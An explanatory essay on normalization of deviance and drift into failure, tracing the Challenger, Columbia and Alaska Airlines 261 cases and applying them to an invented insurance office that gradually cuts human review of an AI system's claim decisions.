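# Drift into Failure and Normalization of Deviance in Organizations That Depend on AI

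## What the two theories claim and which organizations depend on AI

Drift into failure and normalization of deviance are two accounts from safety research of how an organization can lose its protection against accidents even though its staff are competent, mean well and mostly follow the rules. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from NASA's archives after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, and she retraces that work in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). Sidney Dekker, who studies human factors in aviation, set out drift into failure in *Why we need new accident models*, based mainly on an airliner crash. Neither was writing about artificial intelligence, but their accounts are relevant to it because organizations now let AI systems prepare or make decisions that staff used to make, and because checking those decisions costs money.

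### An invented claims office

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. An AI system decides whether to pay each one, and a team of 20 reviewers checks every decision before a letter goes out. The system gets 2% of claims wrong, or 20 a day. The reviewers catch 80% of these errors, so they correct 16 decisions and the other four reach customers.

After six months, the manager's records show that reviewers have changed 1.6% of the decisions they read. Meanwhile, there is a backlog, a rival insurer pays within two days, and head office wants lower costs. Safety researchers call this production pressure, the constant push to deliver more, sooner or at lower cost. The manager moves sixteen reviewers to other work, and the remaining four check one decision in five. The review rate, the share of AI outputs that a person examines before they take effect, has dropped from 100% to 20%. The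 catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers detect among those they examine, is still 80%. Reviewers now see about four faulty decisions a day and correct three of them, so about seventeen reach customers, four times as many as before. The manager can't see this increase in the correction figure, because three corrections in 200 checked decisions is still roughly 1.6%.

A year later the office stops checking a sample and reviews only decisions that customers complain about. All twenty faulty decisions a day now take effect, and if one affected customer in ten complains, the office hears of two. Customers who were overpaid are unlikely to complain, and those whose claims were wrongly refused may believe the refusal was correct. Then the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy that the AI system handles badly, and the error rate rises from 2% to 5%. Fifty wrong decisions now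 go out each day, compared with the ten that would have gone out under full checking. Complaints rise only from two a day to five, which the office could easily attribute to a busy month.

If the office makes too many wrong refusals, it can no longer find and correct its mistakes before families go without a roof or a treatment. The point where this begins is the safety boundary. Operations beyond it produce accidents, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is beforehand. The safety margin is the distance between the office's current operations and that boundary. The manager's two decisions and the new policy each reduced the margin. Yet each had local rationality, meaning it made sense given what the manager knew and what head office wanted at the time.

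### Vaughan on acceptable risk, Dekker on the whole system

Vaughan's theory, normalization of deviance, explains how a group comes to treat signals of danger as normal and acceptable while following its own rules. The deviance is visible mainly to outsiders, and mainly afterwards. The NASA engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's booster rockets repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the joints after a flight. They treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. A successful flight then turned that conclusion into a precedent for the next one. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes people who carried on "as if nothing were wrong" despite repeated evidence to the contrary.

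Vaughan adds the concept of structural secrecy to explain why nobody outside the group stepped in. Division of labour, hierarchy and condensed reporting obscure how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding it. Her theory drew renewed attention in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that investigators reached findings similar to those on Challenger.

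The claims office could go the same way. Its reviewers might notice that the AI system tends to refuse claims with handwritten receipts, find five cases a week, and list the problem in their guidance as a known limitation. When the number reaches ten, they will compare it with five rather than zero.

Dekker's subject is broader. He defines drift into failure as the slow movement of a system's operations, in small steps, toward the edge of safety as scarcity and competition shape everyday decisions, an idea he shares with the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. His main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the thread wore out in the screw-and-nut assembly that moved its horizontal tail. In the 1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval to about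 2,550 hours, in steps that each looked modest compared with the one before. Dekker holds that these extensions broke no rules. But the recovered part showed no sign that mechanics had greased it adequately even at the last scheduled service, so the longer intervals may not fully explain the failure.

In his view, an imbalance in feedback keeps such a movement going. An airline can immediately see how much it saves by greasing less often. It can't see as easily how much safety it has given up, and every flight that lands seems to confirm that it gave up none. Similarly, the claims manager can count the twenty salaries saved but doesn't know how many customers stay silent.

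*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists five features that together may characterize drift. Scarcity and competition put pressure on an organization, and it moves toward failure in small steps. Small differences at the start can determine where it ends up. Its technology is unruly, meaning that managers have less control over it than they think. The fifth and least intuitive feature is that the bodies meant to protect the organization contribute to its failure. Committees, approvals and regulators add so much procedure that the operation's real condition becomes harder to see. At Alaska Airlines, the regulator agreed to longer intervals between inspections of the same assembly, which made those intervals the official standard.

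The two accounts overlap a good deal. In both, ordinary people doing ordinary work under production pressure move toward failure in small steps, encouraged by past success, and Dekker treats normalization of deviance as a critical ingredient of drift. Vaughan reconstructed one agency's decisions launch by launch, from an archive of more than 122,000 pages and thousands of pages of interview transcripts. Dekker's account is more general but rests on thinner evidence. It covers whole networks of airlines, manufacturers and regulators, and draws on accident reports and other people's theories.

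Normalization also differs from drift in that it requires warning signs people can see, which matters for AI. The booster engineers saw the damaged seals, discussed them and wrote them up. Drift can continue without warning signs, or at least without any that people record. Dekker notes that MD-80 technicians never had to record the wear they measured, so the airline had no trend to look at. While the claims office checked everything, its reviewers saw faults that they could come to accept. Once the office waits for complaints, they see very few faults to normalize, but the office can still drift.

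Both ideas go back to the British sociologist Barry Turner, whose book *Man-Made Disasters* appeared in 1978. Turner studied public inquiries into disasters and found that trouble had built up for years beforehand. He called this the incubation period, when events that contradict people's beliefs about their hazards accumulate, unnoticed or misunderstood, until a precipitating event exposes them. The journal article *Barry Turner*, which compares his work with that of the American sociologist Charles Perrow, quotes Vaughan praising Turner for seeing that disasters have long gestation periods, and Dekker counting both normalization of deviance and drift among the ideas that refer to incubation. The link is looser than these quotations may suggest. Chris Ansell, who directs a centre for research on catastrophic risk, points out in *Disaster Incubation* that Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger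 does not use the concept, and that Dekker finds Turner too "Newtonian", or too inclined to look for the broken component that set off the accident.

### Errors, misconduct and normal accidents

Some failures are sudden errors with no history of this kind. For example, a clerk at the insurer might load last year's price table one morning, and the office might send out 300 wrong letters before lunch. Nobody's standards have changed, and the office can correct the mistake by evening. Turner thought that one person's single error rarely produces a disaster in an area people had believed to be secure. Whether an error leads to disaster usually depends on the state of the organization around it, for instance on whether anyone still checks letters before they go out.

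Deliberate misconduct is also something else. Vaughan argues against the picture of managers as "amoral calculators", who break rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. She had begun her NASA research expecting to find just that. A presidential commission had listed several rule violations, and she chose the three most controversial for close study. In each, it turned out, the managers had acted in accordance with NASA's rules|

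Vaughan also cites a review of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which contained evidence that officials had carefully weighed costs and benefits. Calculated harm does occur, and her example is the Ford Pinto, where executives compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives it would save. If the claims manager learns that the refusals are wrong and keeps the system because refusals save money, that is also misconduct, however gradually the office reached that point. Whether the harm was calculated matters for the remedy, because the threat of punishment does little to deter people who believe they are doing their job properly.

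Vaughan's account attributes the Challenger launch to culture and structure, and its drawback is that it leaves less room for the person who saw the danger and spoke up. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most vigorously to the launch, told her that she made him and his colleagues "sound like puppets".

Perrow's theory concerns accidents that can happen without any gradual decline. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some technologies two or more small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected and operators cannot understand. This can happen in systems with interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. The combinations become dangerous when the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with too little slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow called the result a system accident, and held that some are inevitable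 in systems with both properties, however good the safety devices.

The claims office could have a normal accident, in Perrow's sense, in its first week. A software update changes the format of addresses, and the fraud filter mistakes the new format for a sign of fraud. The AI system treats the fraud flag as grounds for refusal, and the reviewers, who see the same flag, agree. This can happen without anyone relaxing a standard. Perrow's and Dekker's theories overlap more than this example suggests, since Dekker also uses complexity to explain why insiders fail to see where they are heading. Drift adds the idea that an organization moves in a particular direction over time, under pressure.

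Perrow also observed, in a passage that *Barry Turner* quotes, that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. This is a weakness in all of these theories, including his own. Many organizations lengthen an interval or make a check less thorough and never have an accident, so case studies of disasters can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident.

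### Three degrees of reliance on AI

An organization depends on AI if its routine decisions or actions rest on AI outputs that it could not quickly replace with human work. It helps to distinguish three degrees of human involvement.

At the lowest degree of dependence, AI advises an assessor, who reads the claim, may look at the system's opinion, and decides. A faulty opinion does harm only if the assessor adopts it. At the middle degree, AI drafts a decision and a person approves it, as in the claims office when reviewers checked every decision. The person starts from a finished answer and has to find a reason to reject it. At the highest degree, AI makes decisions that take effect at once, and people audit some of them later. An audit can limit the damage from a fault but cannot prevent its first occurrence. The office reached this degree for four claims in five when it began checking only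 a sample, and for all claims when it began relying on complaints instead.

An organization can move up a degree of dependence on AI without anyone deciding that it should. If an approver handles sixty drafts an hour, the procedure still requires a person's approval, but in practice the AI system is close to acting alone.

An organization's dependence on AI is separate from how much of the work AI does, and can be tested by asking what would happen if the system were unavailable tomorrow. If an assessor can decide twenty claims a day from scratch, the insurer would need fifty trained assessors to replace the system, but it has only a handful of people who answer complaints. An office where AI only advises may depend on it nearly as much if its assessors have stopped learning how to judge a claim without the advice.

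Dekker describes a similar case, though the output came from a formula. The Gaussian copula, which David Li published in 2000, gave a single number for how likely different pools of loans were to default together. Dekker recounts how investors, banks, ratings agencies and regulators all adopted it, partly because everyone else had, and how its users no longer felt a need to check the quality of the underlying loans. When house prices stopped rising, the defaults came together. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Dekker offers it as an illustration and does not trace any one bank's decisions as Vaughan traced NASA's. It does suggest that many organizations relying on the same output can all be wrong at the same time, a danger that the example of a single claims office leaves out.

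Only observation of people working with AI can show whether reliance on it follows the pattern that Vaughan and Dekker describe. The shuttle and MD-80 cases can suggest what to look for, such as how human checking changes after a long run of good results. A more speculative question is whether the theories apply to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation in them. The claims office illustrates how this might happen, since by the end no person there decides claims, although no one ever proposed that outcome. But a loss of influence may not lead to an accident that prompts an investigation, so theories built from accidents may not apply to it.

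## How NASA came to accept known faults before Challenger and Columbia

Vaughan based her theory on the history of one part, the joint between the steel segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and crews stacked the segments at the launch site. The rim of each segment fitted into a slot in the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around the rocket inside each slot to close the gap, and heat-resistant putty separated them from the burning fuel.

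At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the putty outward. The putty would compress the air in front of it, and the air would press the primary ring into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

In a 1977 pressure test, the metal walls of the joint bent apart, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. The gap could open by about 0.05 inch, enough for the secondary ring to lose contact. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted to change the design. Thiokol doubted the measurements, and NASA settled for larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten the fit. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring might not work. It moved the joint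 to "Criticality 1", the category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Many managers still thought the secondary ring would seal in all but the worst cases.

### The damage from 1981 to 1985

Vaughan reconstructed how NASA responded each time a booster came back damaged. She found that the sequence described earlier repeated from launch to launch, as a danger signal became an acceptable risk and then a precedent.

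Hot gas first eroded a primary O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, cutting 0.053 inch into a ring about a quarter of an inch thick. Thiokol suspected that the gas had come through small holes in the putty and began testing better ways to apply it. Nobody gave the damage a tracking number or reported it at the top-level review before the third flight. For the next two years the rings came back with little or no damage.

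In February 1984, the tenth flight returned with O-ring erosion in two joints. By then Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas coming through the putty could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at three times the pressure of a burning booster. The margin was only 0.005 inch, but it gave NASA a standard for judging erosion. The top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". In 1981 the design was supposed to rule out erosion, but by the spring of 1984 NASA expected it and asked only whether it would stay under the limit.

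One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, crews pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. The putty could hold back the air by itself and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them at ignition. The Rogers Commission counted one damaged joint between segments in the first nine flights. After the increase to 200 pounds, more than half of the missions had one. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure each ring could seal. Having an explanation for the extra damage probably made it less alarming.

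The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, was the coldest so far, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Both boosters were damaged. Soot had blown past primary rings, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effect of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight might show the same damage. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". The cold had been the worst in Florida's history, so it seemed unlikely to recur. At the top-level review in February, nobody mentioned temperature.

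A worse case followed in April, on the seventeenth flight. In the joint that attached the nozzle to one booster, the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. Because of this damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, put a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle. He then waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's. The engineers had decided that the leak test on that joint, at only 100 pounds, had missed a faulty ring, and that testing at 200 pounds would prevent this from happening again.

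Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints between segments should also have been suspect. Mulloy replied that crews were already testing those joints at the higher pressure. His answer addressed the cause of the April damage, but not the wider doubt that the engineers understood erosion as well as they believed.

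### Why the limit kept moving

Vaughan's explanation has three parts, the first of which she calls the production of culture. With each decision to fly, the engineers and managers accepted slightly more damage as normal, and over time they came to share a belief that the joint was safe enough. The condition of the joints after each flight helped sustain this belief. Two flights in the autumn of 1984 came back without damage, which suggested that the problem was under control. The damage in January 1985 seemed to be the result of freak weather. Later, erosion became so frequent that they saw it as routine. The engineers saw the flights one at a time, weeks or months apart, so the pattern was less clear to them than it is in hindsight.

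The second part, the culture of production, explains why the belief kept shifting in favor of flying. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget at the start and judged it by its efficiency, and NASA had promised a rising number of launches to secure its funding. As early as 1973, the Rogers Commission recounts, NASA chose Thiokol to build the boosters because it was the cheapest of four bidders, even though NASA's evaluators had ranked it last on design and development.

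More surprisingly, Vaughan found that the engineers shared these priorities. The records showed that engineers and managers had reached the same conclusions together, whereas she had assumed that managers who cared about the schedule had overruled engineers who cared about safety. The engineers who would oppose the Challenger launch had prepared the analyses that justified earlier flights. Vaughan attributes this to their training as well as to NASA, because engineers learn to work within a budget and to expect to need a strong technical reason before they ask for a redesign. A booster manager told her, "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." He had spent far more time on parachutes, because a booster sank and cost money if its parachute failed.

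The third part, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the group intervened. For example, NASA's flight reviews condensed the engineers' long arguments into a few minutes for senior officials.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Thiokol held a 34-person teleconference about the cold forecast for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Columbia Magazine attributes the reversal to pressure from NASA. According to the Commission, the joints were at 31°F (about -1°C) when Challenger took off.

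The engineers had some evidence from a bench test the previous year, in which they had squeezed a ring and then drawn the metal away from it, as happens when the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But they had no tests showing how a joint would behave at the forecast temperature. The flight record also seemed ambiguous, because soot had passed the rings on a flight at 75°F in October 1985 as well as in the January cold.

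The pattern is clearer in the table the Rogers Commission published after the accident, which includes the flights without damage. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F came back with heat damage to a ring between segments, compared with only three of the nineteen warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The joints did worse in the cold, and NASA already had the data to see this before the accident.

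When Vaughan wrote out the night's events from the transcripts of all the participants, she saw that the three factors she had used to explain the earlier decisions also fitted the teleconference. She had not planned to use them there. Managers and engineers argued fiercely, but they followed their usual rules. They expected a technical case for stopping the launch, and those lower in the hierarchy gave way to those above. One engineer later told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, then added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Vaughan concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster".

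### Conformity or misconduct

Popular retellings often lose this conclusion and use normalization of deviance to mean that people break safety rules, get away with it and break them more often. Vaughan had expected to find something like that, and the waived launch constraint looked like a flagrant example. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". But Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review before a flight and did not forbid the flight. A waiver, which Mulloy had issued each time, was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out the review and that managers had approved an exception.

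The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. He compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, since each flight had gone ahead with O-ring erosion because the last one had survived it. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other shuttle parts, and learned the reason from a 1981 document. NASA regarded the shuttle as inherently risky, so engineers had to state whether they accepted the risks that remained after they had done everything they could to reduce them. She rejects Feynman's comparison because the engineers measured the damage, calculated limits and tested O-rings rather than simply trusting to luck.

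Vaughan has better evidence of how the engineers thought, but Feynman's objection to their reasoning is harder to dismiss, because a player of Russian roulette could also believe that he had done the calculations. The seventeenth flight had exceeded the calculated limit by a wide margin, and NASA explained the excess and kept flying. The analysis was genuine, but by 1985 it was also a way to find reasons to continue. The section on human checking discusses the statistical question of how much a run of successes can prove.

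The Rogers Commission judged the same years more harshly. In its view, managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the faulty design, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk. As the damage grew, they raised how much they accepted and played down the problem in briefings. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, says the commission found that the responsible managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

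Much of the Commission's account agrees with Vaughan's, including how the limit moved, but the two accounts differ on what the managers understood and whether they overrode their engineers. Vaughan argues that the Commission made its mistakes for reasons similar to NASA's. It had three months, so it relied on keyword searches of a huge archive and on investigators who condensed 160 interviews into briefings. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference. The Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch to testify, but none of those who had supported it.

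Even so, not all the documents support her account. In a 1977 report, the Marshall engineer Leon Ray called "no change" in the design unacceptable and listed ways to improve it. He later joined the team that made some of those changes. She says the Commission misrepresented his report, but the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes it correctly. The chapter also quotes a January 1979 memo, which Ray drafted and his superior signed, describing Thiokol's defence of the joint as "completely unacceptable". Early opposition at Marshall was therefore stronger than her example suggests, although she may be right that it weakened after the changes.

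Vaughan's 2004 article shows that the waivers were legitimate, but it doesn't discuss a NASA rule that required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The Commission found that officials at that level apparently never knew about this one. If the Commission was right, Marshall broke at least one rule, perhaps through carelessness or confusion. "No rules were violated" would then be too strong, though the breach wouldn't show that managers gambled with lives.

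### Whether the theory leaves anyone responsible

Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, complained that Vaughan had made him and his colleagues sound like puppets. He was the only one of her NASA and Thiokol interviewees to object to her draft. His own record is hard to fit into her account.

In July 1985, after the nozzle damage, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president for engineering that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause a catastrophe. Vaughan says that NASA's managers and engineers would not have read this as the strong warning it seems to be, because "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts and had lost its emotional force through years of use. This may explain how some readers took the memo, but it doesn't describe the memo very well, since Boisjoly also wrote of the "loss of human life" and of "my honest and very real fear". He also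 identified the process Vaughan would later describe, criticizing the "mistakenly accepted position" that the shuttle could fly without fear of failure while they looked for a solution.

Vaughan can reply that Boisjoly, too, had agreed until the teleconference that the joint was an acceptable risk. He also worked within the culture, she can argue, because he raised his fears through the proper channels and stayed within the hierarchy when he lost the argument. But her evidence also shows that people in that culture could stop a launch. The booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had earlier caused a two-month delay to another flight, and NASA had already postponed Challenger three times. These delays are evidence against the view that NASA was reckless, and equally against the view that nobody could have chosen differently.

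Vaughan's theory is most useful for prevention. If budget pressure, professional habits and the structure of reviews produced the decision, dismissing the managers would have put new people under the same influences. But the managers may still have been responsible. Mulloy had the authority to keep the constraint in force, and Thiokol's managers had the authority to support their engineers. Responsibility can depend on what someone had the power to do and what warnings they had received, even when their decision was normal for their workplace. Her theory helps establish what the managers could reasonably have understood, but it helps little in dividing the blame among them.

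### Foam strikes before Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let in hot gases during re-entry. Chapter 8 of the accident investigation board's report compared the loss of Columbia with that of Challenger and concluded that NASA had not corrected the organizational causes of the Challenger disaster. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote most of that chapter, so it is less independent support for her theory than it may appear. She summarizes its argument in *NASA Cultures*.

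The shuttle's design specifications did not allow foam to strike the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. But the designers expected launch and flight to damage some of the orbiter's thousands of heat-protection tiles, and had already budgeted for replacing them. When the first shuttle came back with foam damage in 1981, NASA therefore treated the damage as a repair job, whereas it had at first treated the O-rings as a safety problem.

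This may also explain a difference that Vaughan noticed in the archives. Before Challenger, engineers wrote worried memos as the erosion worsened. She found no similar series of memos about the foam strikes, although they also worsened at times. Engineers replaced the tiles, the shuttle flew again, and each safe return supported the view that foam was a matter of cost and turnaround time. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. Only months before the Columbia accident, NASA had downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".

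While Columbia was in orbit, some engineers were worried and asked for images of the area the foam had hit, but managers refused. As in the Challenger teleconference, the engineers had a concern and too little data to prove it, though this time they might have been able to get the data if managers had approved the requests. They had a computer model called Crater for predicting the effects of foam impacts, but according to a historian whose work appears in the same volume, the Boeing engineers who used it did not know its limitations. After the accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, still doubted that foam was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

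After 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint and, for a time, had political support for matching its goals to its budget. By 1996, however, Vaughan was describing renewed budget cuts and an administration in which few senior people remembered Challenger. The pressure to launch remained, as did the deference to hierarchy and the habit of treating a familiar anomaly as understood. She correctly predicted another accident, but this is only modest evidence for her theory, because she gave no date and the shuttle was dangerous enough for many people to have expected a second loss. The resemblance between the foam and the O-rings is stronger evidence, because they were unrelated faults that the same agency came to accept in much the same way.

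### Evidence from other industries

Two accidents at one agency can't show whether the process is common elsewhere. Sedlar and colleagues looked for it in other high-risk industries, searching four databases in 2021 and excluding papers that discussed only the shuttle. Of the 33 studies that remained, 14 were about healthcare and the rest covered fields such as oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting.

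The reviewers identified seven recurring themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences. They arranged these in a cycle: people under pressure depart from a procedure, nothing bad happens, and the departure comes to seem safe. In hospitals, for example, staff sometimes disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from anaesthesia, so the operating room is ready sooner. Some train drivers spend whole journeys under caution signals and have come to give those signals less weight. Several studies also suggested that a new safeguard can encourage people to relax the old ones, because they treat the new safeguard as a solution when it was only meant to catch failures.

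The differences between industries are hard to interpret. Production pressure appeared in eleven of the fourteen healthcare papers, but only three of those papers discussed people becoming used to risk. In the energy and process industries, eight of nine papers did. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that medicine's emphasis on individual blame may keep the subject hidden. The difference may also reflect what researchers in each field chose to write about.

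The review's evidence is weak, as its authors largely acknowledge. They count 21 studies that used secondary data and "the remaining 13", which makes 34, not 33. Seven of those 13 were case studies. One person coded all the texts, and nobody formally assessed the quality of the studies or tested the resulting model. The selection of papers is also a problem, because the search used terms such as "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". Such papers will usually describe workplaces where an author thought the idea applied. Perrow saw the same weakness in accident investigations.

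The concept also changed as it came to be used outside NASA. Sedlar and colleagues define it as growing insensitivity to risk among people who repeatedly depart from standard operating procedures without suffering any harm. This definition suits a nurse who skips a barcode scan, but it fits Vaughan's central case poorly, because the engineers she studied followed the procedures while the rocket departed from its specification. An audit for broken rules might catch the nurse, but it would have found little wrong with most of the decisions that led to the Challenger accident.

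## How small, sensible decisions move an organization toward its safety limit

Organizations can drift without visible damage of the kind that NASA's engineers came to accept. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) wanted to explain why so many organizations seem to move in the same direction. He began with the fact that instructions, however detailed, leave people some choice about how and when to do a job. People settle these choices by trying things out, and they tend to keep whatever saves time, money or effort.

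### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen drew the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. An organization that crosses the economic boundary costs too much to survive. One that crosses the workload boundary demands more than its staff can or will do. One that crosses the safety boundary and can't step back may have an accident.

Managers ask for more output at lower cost to avoid economic failure, and staff find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work closer to its safety limit, even though nobody is trying to cause an accident.

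People also vary their methods from day to day, perhaps because a part is missing or a colleague is ill. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would have no overall direction. But each variation is a small experiment, and under the two steady pressures, those that save money or effort are the most likely to become routine. He expects this to move the organization systematically toward the safety boundary.

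A safety campaign counteracts these pressures only while it continues, because the pressures never stop. People also have to judge where the boundary is. In Rasmussen's diagram, the boundary they perceive lies inside the real one, and the gap between them is an error margin. If people come to believe the boundary is farther away than it is, they can use up this margin without meaning to.

Backup safeguards make movement toward the safety limit harder to notice. When an operation has several protections, weakening one has no immediate visible effect because the others still work. How far one department can safely go depends on what other departments have done to their safeguards, which it usually doesn't know. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks were carrying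 excess loads and there were too many passengers. Operations managers had also put the crew under time pressure. The people making these decisions worked in different places and at different times, and each was trying to keep costs down.

Rasmussen also cites court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as evidence that major accidents come from this kind of migration rather than from a coincidence of independent failures. All four ended in disaster, so Perrow's point about selection also applies.

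*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to hospitals. Spare capacity had once let hospitals absorb a surge in patients, but modern management treated much of it as inefficiency and removed it. The paper represents the state of the whole organization as a single "operating point" that moves within the three boundaries. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), an essay on the blog Surfing Complexity, notes that the original diagram instead shows a space that people search as they work. The difference matters in a large organization because its departments can be at different distances from the boundary, although a single point is easier to quantify.

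### A rule for the safety margin

Rasmussen presented his model as a diagram. One simple way to express it in numbers is to track the safety margin from year to year:

margin next year = M − e − w + c + n

Here M is this year's margin, measured in arbitrary points, and an accident happens if it reaches zero. The organization gives up e points a year to save money, and its staff give up w points to save effort. Random variations in how people work add or subtract n points. The organization wins back c points when it becomes worried.

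How worried the organization becomes depends on the margin people think they have, M + b, where b is the amount by which they overestimate the true margin M. Suppose nobody reacts while this perceived margin is 10 points or more. Below 10, the organization makes up half of the perceived shortfall each year, so c = ½ × (10 − M − b).

Two hypothetical claims offices each start with a margin of 16 points. Each year, both give up 2 points to save money and 1 to save effort, with no random variation for now. The accurate office judges its margin correctly, while the overconfident office overestimates it by 4 points.

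| Year | Accurate office: margin | Overconfident office: real margin | Overconfident office: perceived margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Each office's margin settles at 10 − 2(e + w) − b, where the amount recovered in a year equals the amount given up. This is 4 points for the accurate office and zero for the overconfident one. If random variation can remove up to one point a year, losing the full point every year would still leave the accurate office with at least 2. One bad year could bring the overconfident office to zero in year six. Yet by year seven, managers in both offices believe they have a little over 4 points left, so they would probably describe their situations similarly.

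The starting margin doesn't affect where either office settles. If one gained five extra points, for instance by buying better software, it would use them up within a few years. Rasmussen expects real organizations to behave similarly, because when designers widen a margin, people usually adapt until they are working close to the boundary again.

A run of good years can also make people overconfident. Suppose the accurate office has settled at a margin of 4 points, and each year without an accident then adds half a point to its overestimate of that margin. In ten years its real margin falls to zero, while the margin its managers perceive rises from 4 points to almost 5.

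Morrison and Wears built a fuller computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, using a system dynamics model, in which quantities affect one another through feedback over simulated time. They took from Rasmussen the idea that pressure for better performance makes the boundary of acceptable performance itself drift. This can push an organization into "flirting with the margin", where it operates at very high risk of a catastrophe. The simulated organizations behaved as Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios, which suggests that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift. The simulation is weaker evidence that they do so in practice, because Morrison and Wears built it from his description and then compared the results with that description.

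### How the greasing interval grew at Alaska Airlines

The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 killed 88 people. The threads that wore out were on a bronze nut that ran along a harder screw. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), gives a history of the greasing schedule that differs slightly from Dekker's.

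| Year | Flight hours between greasings (Dekker) | Flight hours between greasings (NTSB) | Change (NTSB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 700 | |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 500 | −29% |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +100% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1,200 | +20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1,600 | +33% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 2,550 | +59% |

Dekker's figures put the airline's four extensions at between 20% and 59%. Each looks modest beside the total, since the final interval was 8.5 times the 300 hours at the bottom of the manufacturer's original range. The NTSB describes a less steady progression. In 1987 the airline started greasing at every B check, a type of scheduled inspection, instead of at every other one. This shortened the interval to 500 hours, but the airline doubled it the following year.

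Dekker's starting point is also questionable. The 300 to 350 hours come from an engineering standard that the manufacturer, Douglas, issued in 1964. Douglas's first maintenance planning documents for airlines recommended 600 to 900 hours, so Alaska's interval in 1985 was within the recommendation. Its interval in 1996 was about three to four times the original recommendation, but shorter than Douglas's latest recommendation of 3,600 hours.

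The total increase was large on any of these counts, but the steps were not especially small. Under a programme the airline adopted in 1995, it generally needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to lengthen a maintenance check interval by more than 10%. Every extension in the table was larger than 10%.

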